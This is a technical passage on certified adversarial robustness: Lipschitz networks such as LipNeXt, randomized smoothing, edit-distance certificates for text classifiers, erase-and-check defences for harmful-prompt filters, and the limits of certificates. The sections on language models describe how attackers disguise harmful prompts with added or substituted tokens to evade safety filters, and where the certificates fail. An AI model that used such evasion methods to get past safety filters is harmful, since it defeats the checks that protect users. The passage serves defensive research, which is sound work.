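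Orthogonal layers avoid this problem. A square matrix $W$ is orthogonal if $W^\top W = I$, which means it rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Its constant is exactly 1, and so is the constant of a product of any number of such matrices. Because the layers don't shrink vectors, differences between classes can persist to the output.

To turn the constant into a radius, let $m$ be the gap between the top two scores. An attacker who moves the input by $r$ can move the score vector by at most $Kr$. The most damaging use of that movement is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up by the same amount, $Kr/\sqrt{2}$ each. The gap then shrinks by $\sqrt{2}Kr$, so the prediction cannot change within

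$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,K}.$$

Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives its top two classes scores of 1.3 and 0.9. The gap is 0.4, so the certified radius is 0.4/√2, or about 0.28. An attacker who changes the input by that distance could at most tie the two scores at 1.1. The other classes are further behind, so they would need a larger change to the input. The scores come from the same forward pass as the prediction, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation.

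Shrinking the scores doesn't help, since halving them halves both $m$ and $K$. The network has to learn to separate the classes by a wide gap while keeping $K$ low, and this tends to reduce its accuracy.

### LipNeXt

Orthogonal layers take a lot of computation to train. Many earlier methods stored an unconstrained matrix and converted it into an orthogonal one whenever they needed it, for example by computing a matrix inverse. LiResNet, from 2023, instead estimated each block's Lipschitz constant by power iteration and penalised the product of these constants in the loss. *LipNeXt*, a January 2026 paper, reports that most networks of this kind had 32 million weights or fewer, and presents a network of the same name with one to two billion.

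LipNeXt keeps its weight matrices orthogonal throughout training by multiplying each one by a small rotation:

$$X \leftarrow X \exp(\Delta), \qquad \Delta^\top = -\Delta.$$

Computing a matrix exponential exactly is slow, but large networks train with small steps, so $\Delta$ is small and the first few terms of the series $I + \Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^2 + \dots$ are usually enough. When the norm of $\Delta$ is below 0.05, the program stops at the squared term, and the first term it drops has a norm of at most about 0.00002. The approximation adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. Small errors still build up, so at the end of each epoch the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

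The network also needs to combine information from neighbouring parts of an image. Convolutions usually do this, but the paper gives a theorem that a single-channel convolution preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly flips the sign of its values. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of the channels by one step, a sixteenth in each of four directions, and leaves the rest in place. Without shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

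(The published proof has a gap, and the theorem fails for some filters as wide as the image, such as (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 on an image four pixels wide. It does hold for filters no more than half the image's width. The certificate isn't affected, because it needs only the fact that shifts preserve distance.)

Each block adds a learned position signal to its input, applies an orthogonal matrix, shifts some channels, and applies the inverse of that matrix. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels. Taking an absolute value never moves two numbers further apart. The final pooling layer, which computes the Euclidean length of each channel across all positions, also has a Lipschitz constant of 1. The design has no attention layers because their Lipschitz constants are hard to control.

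Each of the 32 blocks has two square matrices, so the networks have about 1.07 billion weights in these blocks with 4,096 channels and 2.15 billion with 5,792. The table compares these networks with earlier ones on ImageNet. Training times are in minutes per epoch on a machine with eight H100 GPUs.

| Network | Weights | Generated training images | Minutes per epoch | Clean / certified, ℓ2 radius 36/255 | Clean / certified, ℓ2 radius 1 |
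|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 5.3 | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | – | 49.0% / 38.3% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 10.5 | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | – | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 8.9 | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 17.8 | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

The larger LipNeXt has about 40 times as many weights as LiResNet but takes only 3.4 times as long per epoch. One reason is that it trains stably in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that GPUs process quickly. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in that format and had to use 32-bit numbers.

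Its certified accuracy of 41.2% is 6.2 points above LiResNet's but only half a point above that of BRONet with generated images, which is about one twenty-fifth the size. The results at the two radii come from separately trained models, so an operator would have to choose a radius before training.

The certificates assume that the layers are exactly orthogonal, but computers store rounded numbers. If rounding left each of the 32 blocks with a Lipschitz constant of 1.001 instead of 1, the product would be about 1.03 and every certified radius would be about 3% too large. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in earlier Lipschitz certifiers, which is a reason to check for rounding errors before relying on a certificate for perturbations close to the certified radius.

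LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 57.0% is far below that of an unconstrained model. The classifier in Carlini and colleagues' 2022 smoothing system, which has 305 million weights, got 88.6% of clean ImageNet images right. The best current models are at least that accurate, so LipNeXt trails them by at least 31.6 points, though part of the gap may come from differences in training data.

LipNeXt also certifies less than smoothing does. At nearly the same radius, Zargarbashi and colleagues' smoothed model reached 56.1%, but it needed 2,000 passes per image, where LipNeXt needs one. LipNeXt's single pass is large, though. If the two-billion-weight version divides an image into 14 × 14 positions, as many vision transformers do, it needs about 420 billion multiplications per image. That is around 100 times as many as ResNet-50, a common image classifier, but a twentieth of what 2,000 ResNet-50 passes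 would take.

### Training a model for smoothing

Training a network for smoothing can also take a lot of computation. Adding noise to the training images takes little, but methods that train for larger certified radii need much more. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati, 2022) measured three of these methods on a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network. SmoothMix took 5 times as long as standard training, MACER took 21 times as long, and SmoothAdv, a form of adversarial training that attacks the smoothed classifier, took 46 times as long. The extra training does not reduce the number of passes per certificate.

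Vaishnavi and colleagues shortened training by reusing a robust model as a teacher. They trained the new model to match the teacher's class probabilities on noisy images, which adds one forward pass of the teacher to ordinary training. Training three CIFAR-10 networks this way took 11.7 hours, compared with 96.2 hours for SmoothMix, and produced slightly larger average certified radii.

The 11.7 hours exclude the 19 hours spent training the teacher. Counting both reduces the saving from a factor of eight to a factor of three, although a company that retrains often could spread the teacher's training time over many models. A small teacher can also limit how robust the new model becomes. On ImageNet, 50-layer networks that learned from 18-layer teachers had about the same average radius as those teachers, 12% to 17% below that of 50-layer networks trained directly with the robust methods.

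### Is the accuracy gap closing?

Adversarially trained networks also lose clean accuracy, so part of the loss comes from robustness and would exist without any proof. De Palma's teachers and students share an architecture, which helps separate that part from the loss caused by making a network verifiable. At 8/255, the teacher was correct on 78.2% of clean images and the certifiable student on 55.1%, so making the network verifiable lowered clean accuracy by about 23 points. At 2/255, it lowered accuracy by about seven points.

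De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits at the larger radius. The results fit that view, since several years of new training methods have moved certified accuracy at 8/255 by about half a point. But SortNet certifies 40.4% there, so the ReLU networks' ceiling near 36% can't be a limit on certification in general. SortNet does much worse than the ReLU networks at 2/255, though, and nobody has yet explained how to get the best results at both radii. Mangal and colleagues also argue that the loss is avoidable in principle, which counts against an inherent gap.

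Progress has been faster for ℓ2 distance. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, Leino and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 58.4% in 2021. LiResNet reached 69.8%, and the largest LipNeXt, which has 512 million weights and was trained with extra images from a diffusion model, reached 81.7% with a clean accuracy of 92.7%. This target is easier than those in the ℓ∞ results above, because the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 are about three times as far from the image as the edge of this ℓ2 ball.

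Some of the improvement comes from scale, but the gains are small for the increase in size. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, widening LipNeXt from 1,024 to 4,096 channels multiplied the number of weights by 16 and raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Adding depth stopped helping after 64 blocks. On the full ImageNet at radius 36/255, going from one billion weights to two billion added 0.9 points. If every further doubling added the same, LipNeXt would need about 17 more doublings to match the smoothed model's 56.1%.

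Training data may matter more than network size. Without extra images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 million to 256 million weights raised its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.5 points but lowered its certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, a sign of overfitting. Adding generated images reversed that decline, and on ImageNet it raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 3.1 points without enlarging the network. The two-billion-weight LipNeXt was trained without generated images, and the LipNeXt paper leaves training on large collections of captioned images to future work.

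## Certificates for language models

Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and any two tokens are either the same or different. An attacker therefore can't change a token slightly, the way they can slightly brighten a pixel. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that ℓp distances don't directly apply to text for this reason. The usual replacement is edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another.

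With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 200-token text has about 20 million neighbours within a radius of one edit and roughly 200 trillion within a radius of two, so no certifier can check them one by one.

A single edit can also change the right answer. Deleting "not" from "not a good film" reverses the review, so a sentiment classifier that gives both versions the same label must be wrong on one of them.

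Free-form output adds another difficulty because it has no single label to certify. Most certificates for language models therefore cover a classifier, such as a filter that screens prompts before they reach a chatbot.

### Deleting words at random

*CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) adapts randomised smoothing to edits. It makes each copy of the input by deleting each word independently with probability $q$, often 90%, instead of adding Gaussian noise.

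Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ words. With probability $q^r$, the random deletion removes all of them, and the remaining words could just as well have come from the original text. The attack can therefore affect at most a share $1 - q^r$ of the copies. At worst, all of those votes move from the winning class to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by $2(1 - q^r)$. If $\Delta$ is a lower bound on the lead before the attack, the certified radius is

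$$r = \left\lfloor \log_q\left(1 - \frac{\Delta}{2}\right) \right\rfloor.$$

Huang and colleagues prove that substitutions are the worst case, so the same radius covers insertions and deletions.

At a deletion rate of 90%, one replaced word can affect 10% of the copies, so the lead must be more than 20 points. Six words can affect 47%, which requires a lead of 94 points. Seven can affect 52%, so no lead is large enough. The radius therefore can't exceed 6 at this rate, however many samples the certifier takes. The limit is 3 at a rate of 80% and 13 at 95%.

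The experiments used 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 to certify it, at 95% confidence, while image papers usually require 99.9%. The base classifier was RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The table gives the deletion rate that Huang and colleagues highlight for each dataset. The times are for one A100 GPU at a deletion rate of 90%.

| Dataset | Average words | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy, ordinary / smoothed | Median radius, in words | Time per text |
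|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (topics) | 38 | 80% | 94.8% / 93.3% | 2 | 2.4 s |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 90% | 93.5% / 88.3% | 2 | 3.3 s |
| Spam-assassin (spam) | 228 | 90% | 98.0% / 97.8% | 6 | 3.3 s |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 90% | 99.2% / 98.3% | 6 | 4.8 s |
| SatNews (unreliable news) | 385 | 95% | 94.2% / 92.1% | 8 | 5.8 s |

On spam and LUN, the median radius is at the limit for that deletion rate. About 94 unanimous votes would be enough to reach it, so most of the 4,000 samples help only with texts where the vote is less decisive. Film reviews do worse because their sentiment can depend on one or two words, while evidence of spam is spread across the message. Deleting 99% of the words, which leaves about two in a typical copy, raised the median radius for spam to 25 but lowered accuracy to 84.2%.

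Deletion also reduces the computation in each forward pass. Five thousand copies at a tenth of the original length contain as many words as 500 full texts. RanMASK, an earlier method, replaces words with a mask symbol, so its copies stay at full length, and it took 13.9 seconds per spam message. Its certificate covers only substitutions, so it no longer applies if an attacker inserts a single word. Zargarbashi and colleagues' single-pass substitute would avoid most of the sampling in either method, but its guarantee holds only on average.

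Some certificates described as covering insertions and deletions cover almost none. Text-CRS, from 2024, covers only edits that keep the total distance words move within a limit. Deleting the first word of a 200-word text moves the other 199 words one place each and the resulting gap 199 places to the end, for a total of 398 places, but Text-CRS can certify at most 200. Huang and colleagues show that its edit-distance radius is zero for any text longer than two words.

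More recent methods either increase the certified radius or reduce the computation needed. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of words from longer texts, and reports certified regions with up to $10^{30}$ times as many texts. Because each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by several million, this increase is equivalent to only four or five more edits.

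*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) removes the sampling. It trains a convolutional classifier whose scores can change by only a limited amount per edit, so one forward pass gives both the label and the radius. This is four orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods, but verified accuracy on AG-News is only 38.8% at one edit and 13.9% at two. These are character edits, which are smaller than the word edits in the table.

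*CluCERT* (2025) applies smoothing to large language models and computes the radius on a filtered version of the input. That radius applies to the text the user sent only if the proof also covers edits that change what the filter keeps.

### Erase-and-check

A filter for harmful prompts only needs protection against attacks that make harmful prompts look harmless, because attackers have little reason to do the reverse. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) bases its certificate on this asymmetry. Its procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the prompt and on versions of it with some tokens erased, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

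Suppose the filter flags a certain harmful prompt, and an attacker disguises it by adding up to 20 tokens. If the procedure tries erasing every set of tokens the attacker could have added, one of the resulting versions is the original prompt. The filter flags that version, so the procedure rejects the disguised prompt. The proof works for any filter, and if the filter is deterministic, the guarantee has no failure probability. The guarantee does not cover harmful prompts that the filter would have missed without the disguise, or attackers who reword the request instead of adding to it.

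The number of filter calls depends on where the attacker can put the extra tokens. For a prompt that is 200 tokens long when it arrives, the counts are:

| Position of the added tokens | Up to 3 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 4 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | 598 | 3,811 |
| Scattered | 1.3 million | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |

The certified detection rate is the filter's detection rate on undisguised harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% when they used the chatbot Llama 2 as the filter. A small classifier, DistilBERT, detected all 120 test prompts after training on 400 others from the same collection. With only 120 prompts, the true rate could be as low as 97.5% at 95% confidence, and harmful prompts from other sources may be harder to detect.

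The procedure also has to let harmless prompts through, and each extra version adds another chance of a false flag. If the filter wrongly flagged each version with an independent probability of 0.1%, a harmless prompt would pass 21 checks 98% of the time but 3,811 checks only 2% of the time. The versions are similar, though, so the errors overlap and the loss should be smaller. But some erased versions of harmless prompts do look harmful. For example, erasing the first four words of "Explain why nobody should build a bomb" leaves "build a bomb".

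On harmless prompts, Kumar and colleagues measured 97% accuracy with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT when erasing up to 20 tokens from the end. When erasing a block of up to 30 tokens from anywhere in the prompt, DistilBERT's accuracy was still 98.3%, probably because its training data included erased versions of harmless prompts. Llama 2 had no such training, and its accuracy and running time became much worse beyond 12 tokens.

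Those prompts averaged only about 14 tokens, though. A 14-token prompt has only 105 blocks to erase, so DistilBERT took 0.30 seconds whether the limit was 20 tokens or 30. At the same speed per version, 3,811 versions would take about 11 seconds, and longer text would slow each one down. The procedure took 28 seconds for up to six scattered tokens, even on these short prompts. Kumar and colleagues also tried checking a random 30% of the versions in the suffix case. In under 0.03 seconds, this caught over 90% of the attacks they generated, but it provides no certificate.

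In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) use smoothing to protect filters against substitutions, which erase-and-check doesn't cover. They certified a GPT-4o filter to an average radius of 2.02 tokens by replacing tokens at random. They certified a Llama-3-8B filter to 6.41 when the attacker could change only a padded region at the end. They point out that 20 extra tokens can turn a harmful request into a harmless one, for instance by telling the chatbot to refuse and explain the danger. A larger radius could therefore cover prompts whose correct label has changed.

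### Bound propagation through attention

Smoothing can certify a filter as large as GPT-4o, but bound propagation is much harder to apply because modern language models are transformers, whose attention layers are difficult to bound.

For each token, an attention layer compares a query vector with a key vector from every token in the text. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values. In an affine layer, the certifier multiplies uncertain numbers by fixed weights, but in an attention layer it has to multiply uncertain numbers by each other twice, first queries by keys and then softmax weights by values.

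Softmax loosens the bounds further because bounding each weight separately loses the constraint that the weights add up to 1. If two tokens each have a score between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both tokens have a value of 1, their weighted average is always 1, but adding the two weight ranges gives [0.24, 1.76].

*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) removes this error by finding the lowest possible average exactly. The average is lowest when tokens with values below some cut-off get their highest possible scores and the rest get their lowest. The certifier can sort the values and try each cut-off, so 200 tokens need about 200 checks instead of $2^{200}$. But the score ranges and value bounds still come from CROWN-style propagation, and any looseness in them remains.

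These verifiers are still far from handling a chatbot. The experiments in *Vertex-Softmax* use attention blocks in the style of vision transformers. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) considers only encoders, which classify text rather than generate it. Size is one obstacle. The standard version of BERT, an encoder from 2018 with 110 million weights, computes roughly 22 million intermediate values for a 200-token text. VGG-16, the largest network in Singh and colleagues' tests, has only 13.6 million neurons, and verifying it took 15 minutes per image. Today's language models are thousands of times larger than BERT.

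*Precise Verification of Transformers* certifies a ball around the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, rather than all texts within some edit distance. The ball covers a synonym only if the synonym's embedding is close enough, and it covers no insertions or deletions, because those change the number of tokens. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (2025) describes PatchCensor, which certifies vision transformers against altered patches without bounding attention. It runs the transformer with many different attention masks and combines the predictions, much as erase-and-check does with erased tokens.

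### Certifying generated text

A certificate that a chatbot's answer stays the same word for word would be hard to obtain and not very useful, since many different answers are acceptable. It would also take a lot of computation. Each generated token normally takes a forward pass, so smoothing a 200-token answer with 10,000 noisy copies would take two million passes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes the usual sample counts as impractical for large generative models and studies how much radius and accuracy are lost with fewer samples.

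*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) distinguishes two guarantees. Stability means that the next token stays the same, while validity means only that an attacker can't force an output from a predefined harmful set. The attacker alters training data rather than the prompt, so the defence trains many models on separate parts of the data and has them vote on each token.

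Suppose 50 of 100 models vote to start with "Sorry", 46 with "Unfortunately" and 4 with "Sure". An attacker needs to corrupt only three models to make "Unfortunately" win, but 30 to make "Sure" win. If only "Sure" counts as harmful, breaking the validity guarantee therefore takes 30 corrupted models rather than three. Extending the guarantee to a whole answer is harder, because changing one token changes the probabilities of every later one. The defence also has to run all 100 models for every token.

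Other methods bound the probability of a bad answer. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025) bounds how likely a model is to produce each of a finite set of off-topic responses, by limiting how far the model's probabilities can diverge from those of a reference model. Even if each bound is low, the probabilities can add up across many responses. If a million responses each have a probability of up to one in a hundred million, their total could be 1%.

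*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) bounds the probability of harmful output for a single prompt, using the same Clopper-Pearson intervals as smoothing. If 3,000 sampled answers are all harmless, the probability of harm is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million harmless answers. The paper's main contribution is a faster way to find a lower bound, by first searching the continuations most likely to be harmful. A lower bound can prove that a model is unsafe on that prompt, but not that it is safe. Neither bound covers a reworded prompt, because the perturbation set contains only the original.

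*C-SafeGen* (2026) instead certifies a generation configuration, meaning a choice of decoding method and safety measures, by giving a high-confidence upper bound on the risk of unsafe output. However, it defines that risk by the score of a separate guard model, so an unsafe answer that the guard scores as safe adds almost nothing to the certified risk.

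## What a certificate does not cover

A certificate covers only the perturbation set the developer chose, and attackers can go outside it. Most of the methods described so far certify small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ balls. Many changes that a person would barely notice, or would notice and ignore, fall well outside these balls.

The table gives the size of three such changes to a 224 × 224 colour image. For comparison, the largest ℓ2 radius in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results was 3.0, and the usual ℓ∞ benchmark radius is 8/255, or about 0.03.

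| Change | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel becomes 10 brightness levels lighter | 15.2 | 0.04 |
| The image shifts sideways by one pixel, moving a black-to-white edge that runs from top to bottom | 25.9 | 1 |
| A white sticker covers 20 × 20 black pixels, under 1% of the image | 34.6 | 1 |

Rotating the image by one degree moves the pixels at its edges by about two positions, so small rotations are also outside both balls.

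Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, made large but visually subtle changes to images. The classifiers mislabeled the altered images, and the certifiers still issued large radii for them. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) generated new handwritten digits rather than altering existing ones, and asked people what the digits were. Two certified classifiers misread them, although the stronger one had certificates for 94.2% of MNIST test images at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Neither attack disproved a certificate, because the certificates covered only small changes to particular images.

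A certificate in one norm may not cover small changes measured in another. Cullen and colleagues calculate how much of one norm's ball fits inside another's. For an input with $d$ values, an ℓ2 certificate of radius $r$ covers ℓ∞ attacks only up to $r/\sqrt{d}$. On ImageNet, a radius of 3.0 therefore covers changes of about two brightness levels per pixel, and a radius of 1.0 covers less than one level. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* certifies in ℓ2 but considers ℓ∞ attacks, and it warns that its certificate is not full protection against them.

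### Certificates for other kinds of change

Some of these changes can be certified separately. Mangal and colleagues describe work that expresses a transformation through a few parameters, such as the angle of a rotation, and defines the ball around those parameters instead of the pixels.

Brightness is the simplest case. Suppose back-substitution has reduced the lower bound on the lead to a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights $a_i$. If an attacker can change each pixel separately by up to $B$, the bound can fall by $B\sum|a_i|$. A brightness change of up to $B$ shifts every pixel by the same amount, so the bound can fall by only $B\,|\sum a_i|$. With three pixels and weights of 3, −2 and −2, the bound can fall by 7$B$ in the first case and $B$ in the second, so the certifier can cover a much larger change when it is a change in brightness.

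Rotations take more work because pixel values don't change linearly with the angle. A certifier can split the angles into narrow ranges and bound each pixel's value over each one. Covering 5 degrees either way in ranges of a tenth of a degree would take 100 bound computations per image.

For patches, one method classifies many versions of the image, each showing only a narrow vertical band, and takes a vote. With 224 bands that are 19 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 50 of them. Changing 50 votes can cut the winner's lead by at most 100, so a lead of more than 100 proves that no patch of that width can change the result, wherever the attacker puts it. The certificate takes 224 forward passes, far fewer than ordinary smoothing requires.

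Each of these certificates covers only its own kind of change, though, so a rotated image with a sticker on it would need another certificate. Mangal and colleagues doubt that anyone can define a perturbation set containing every image that looks the same to a person. A second neural network could judge similarity, but an attacker could fool both networks at once. Mangal and colleagues defend ℓp robustness as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses and a starting point for certifying other changes. That seems fair, but an operator who expects stickers on road signs still needs a patch certificate.

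### What a certificate on a received input establishes

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. Their main objection is that an attacker may already have altered the input before it is certified. In a benchmark, the certifier starts from a clean image with a known label, so no adversarial example lies within the certified radius. In use, the operator knows only that every input within the radius gets the same label, and that label may be wrong.

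Suppose a certifier proves an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for an image that the model labels as a speed limit sign. There are several possible histories:

- Nobody altered the image. The label may be right or wrong, as with any prediction.
- An attacker moved the image by 0.4. The original would have received the same label, so the attack changed nothing.
- An attacker moved a picture of a stop sign by 2.0. The model may have labelled the original correctly, in which case the attack worked.

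The operator sees the same label and the same radius each time.

Mangal and colleagues seem to contradict this by proving that a certified input is never an adversarial example. But their theorem assumes that the attacker stays within the certified distance, and it counts an input as adversarial only if its label differs from the original's. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction cannot change within that distance, but the two groups disagree about whether an operator can rely on the attacker staying within it.

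Requiring a certificate does make a successful attack harder. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), an earlier paper from Cullen's group, notes that an input just across a class boundary would have a radius of about zero, which would probably prompt a closer look. If the system accepts only inputs with a radius of at least 0.5, the attacker has to move the image at least 0.5 past the boundary. If the original also had a certified radius of 0.5, the two balls can't overlap, because all the inputs in one get a different label from those in the other. The attacker then has to move the image by more than 1.0. This may not be much of an obstacle on a large photograph, since lightening every pixel by one level moves it by 1.5.

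Cullen and colleagues also make several practical objections. An attacker can use a certificate to rule out places to search for adversarial examples, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. A radius of 2 means little unless one knows how far apart the application's inputs are. Results on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet may not carry over to other data. Few papers compare the computing needs of different kinds of certifier, and most of the code is still at the research stage.

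Their broadest worry is that words like "guarantee" will lead operators to neglect other protections, so that certificates become "security theater". They don't test this prediction, but support it with an analogy to differential privacy, a method for protecting personal data, where researchers have raised similar concerns.

### The case for certificates

Mangal and colleagues made the case for certification two years before this critique, and much of it still applies. A certificate holds against every attack within its perturbation set, including ones nobody has invented yet. A developer who certifies a model against changes of up to 8/255 doesn't have to revisit that claim whenever someone publishes a stronger attack. This ends the cycle of broken defences within the set, but attackers can still use changes outside it.

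Certification before release also gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack, subject to the assumptions described earlier. On live queries, the system can abstain when it has no certificate. Cullen and colleagues come close to agreeing with this use, since they consider the absence of a certificate the only reliable information an operator can act on. They also accept that partial protection improves security, but think the false confidence may outweigh that benefit.

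### What abstention costs

If a system abstains on a share $a$ of its queries, Lorenz and colleagues write its average cost per query as

$$c_{\text{total}} = c_{\text{model}} + a\,c_{\text{fallback}}.$$

The full cost of the model applies to every query because the system tries the model first. The abstention rate is one minus the certified ratio. (Certified accuracy would be the wrong figure, because the system doesn't know which of its certified predictions are wrong.)

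Lorenz and colleagues certified three small MNIST networks with linear bounds at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03. The table applies their certified ratios, and the ratio from Zargarbashi and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet model, to a service with 10,000 queries a day, assuming a person takes 10 seconds to handle each query the system can't certify.

| Model | Certified ratio | Queries sent to a person | Staff time per day |
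|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 51.9% | 4,810 | 13.4 hours |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 70.4% | 2,960 | 8.2 hours |
| MNIST, certified training | 96.4% | 360 | 1 hour |
| ImageNet, smoothing, ℓ2 radius 0.14 | 70.06% | 2,994 | 8.3 hours |

Most of this work is unnecessary when nobody is attacking. The ordinary MNIST network was correct on 98.3% of images, so at least 4,640 of the 4,810 queries would have had the right label anyway. Certified training removes most of the abstentions. It didn't lower accuracy on this easy task, though it does on harder ones. On ImageNet, staff would check 2,994 queries, but about 1,400 wrong predictions would have certificates, so staff would not see them.

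Lorenz and colleagues put a person's response time at roughly 1,000 times the model's. Average processing time per query would then be 37 times the model's own with certified training and 482 times with ordinary training. Increasing the radius from 0.03 to 0.05 lowers the ordinary network's certified ratio to 3.5%, so nearly every query would go to a person. With certified training, the ratio falls only to 94.8%.

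An automatic fallback takes less time but may be less accurate. If the model is right 98% of the time and a simpler fallback is right 80% of the time, overall accuracy would be about 97% at the lowest MNIST abstention rate and 89% at the highest. Some systems can refuse instead, as when a login system denies access to someone it can't identify.

These figures come from ordinary test images, but an attacker can cause abstentions on purpose. Lorenz and colleagues found that tampering with a model's training could make it abstain on most of the attacker's inputs. An operator therefore needs spare capacity, or a rule for what happens when the fallback is full. In the example, handling all 10,000 queries by hand would take almost 28 hours of work a day.

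### Shrinking regions and uneven classes

The noise that smoothing uses to produce a certificate also changes which inputs the classifier assigns to each class, and some classes lose many more inputs than others.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) proves that, with enough noise, smoothing shrinks any bounded region of inputs assigned to one class, and that a ball-shaped region eventually disappears. Suppose the base classifier assigns a class to exactly the inputs within a distance of 10 from some CIFAR-10 image. Gaussian noise on the image's 3,072 values has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{3{,}072}$, or about 55σ. At σ = 0.12 that is 6.7, so nearly all noisy copies of the central image stay inside the region. At σ = 0.25 it is 13.9, so nearly all of them land outside and the smoothed classifier never returns that class.

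The CIFAR-10 classifiers were trained on noisy images and then smoothed at the same noise level. The average radius in the table includes all images, with a radius of zero for misclassified ones.

| σ | Accuracy, worst class | Accuracy, best class | Average radius, correct images | Average radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
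| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

More noise kept raising the average radius of the correctly classified images, since the radius for a given vote share is proportional to σ. But it also caused more misclassifications, so the average radius over all images peaked at around σ = 0.50. Cats did worst at both σ = 0.12 and σ = 1.00. Class accuracy is uneven even without smoothing, ranging from 78% to 96% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, but the gap at σ = 1.00 is about three times as wide.

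Training on noisy images helps a lot. Without it, more than three-quarters of the classes had zero accuracy at σ = 0.5. But some classes still have low accuracy with it, and training on too many noisy copies can make the worst class worse. At σ = 0.25, training on 10 noisy copies of each image instead of one raised the worst class's accuracy from 55% to 68%, while 50 copies lowered it to 48%.

Mohapatra and colleagues recommend avoiding high noise levels. An operator should also check certified accuracy for each class, because the average can be high even when the model almost never gets one class right. The guarantee of Zargarbashi and colleagues' single-pass substitute can also hold in that case, since it bounds only the average error rate.

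### Limits in high dimensions

Smoothing gives ℓ2 certificates, which cover very little ℓ∞ distance on large images. Covering an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255 on ImageNet requires an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, the largest certifiable radius is about 3.8 times the noise level σ, so σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

Other kinds of noise don't get round this. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, studied a broad class of distributions that add independent noise to each value. For $p > 2$, they proved that the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks with the number of input values at least as fast as

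$$\frac{1}{d^{\,1/2 - 1/p}}.$$

For ℓ∞, the largest radius that randomized smoothing can certify shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. Gaussian noise already achieves this rate, so a better choice of noise can improve the radius only by a constant factor. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) mentions a proposed remedy that samples from two distributions, but notes that it adds computation.

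The limit is less severe when $d$ grows only because the images have higher resolution. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples $d$ and halves the ℓ∞ radius at a given noise level. But averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the noise, so a classifier could tolerate twice as much noise, which would restore the radius.

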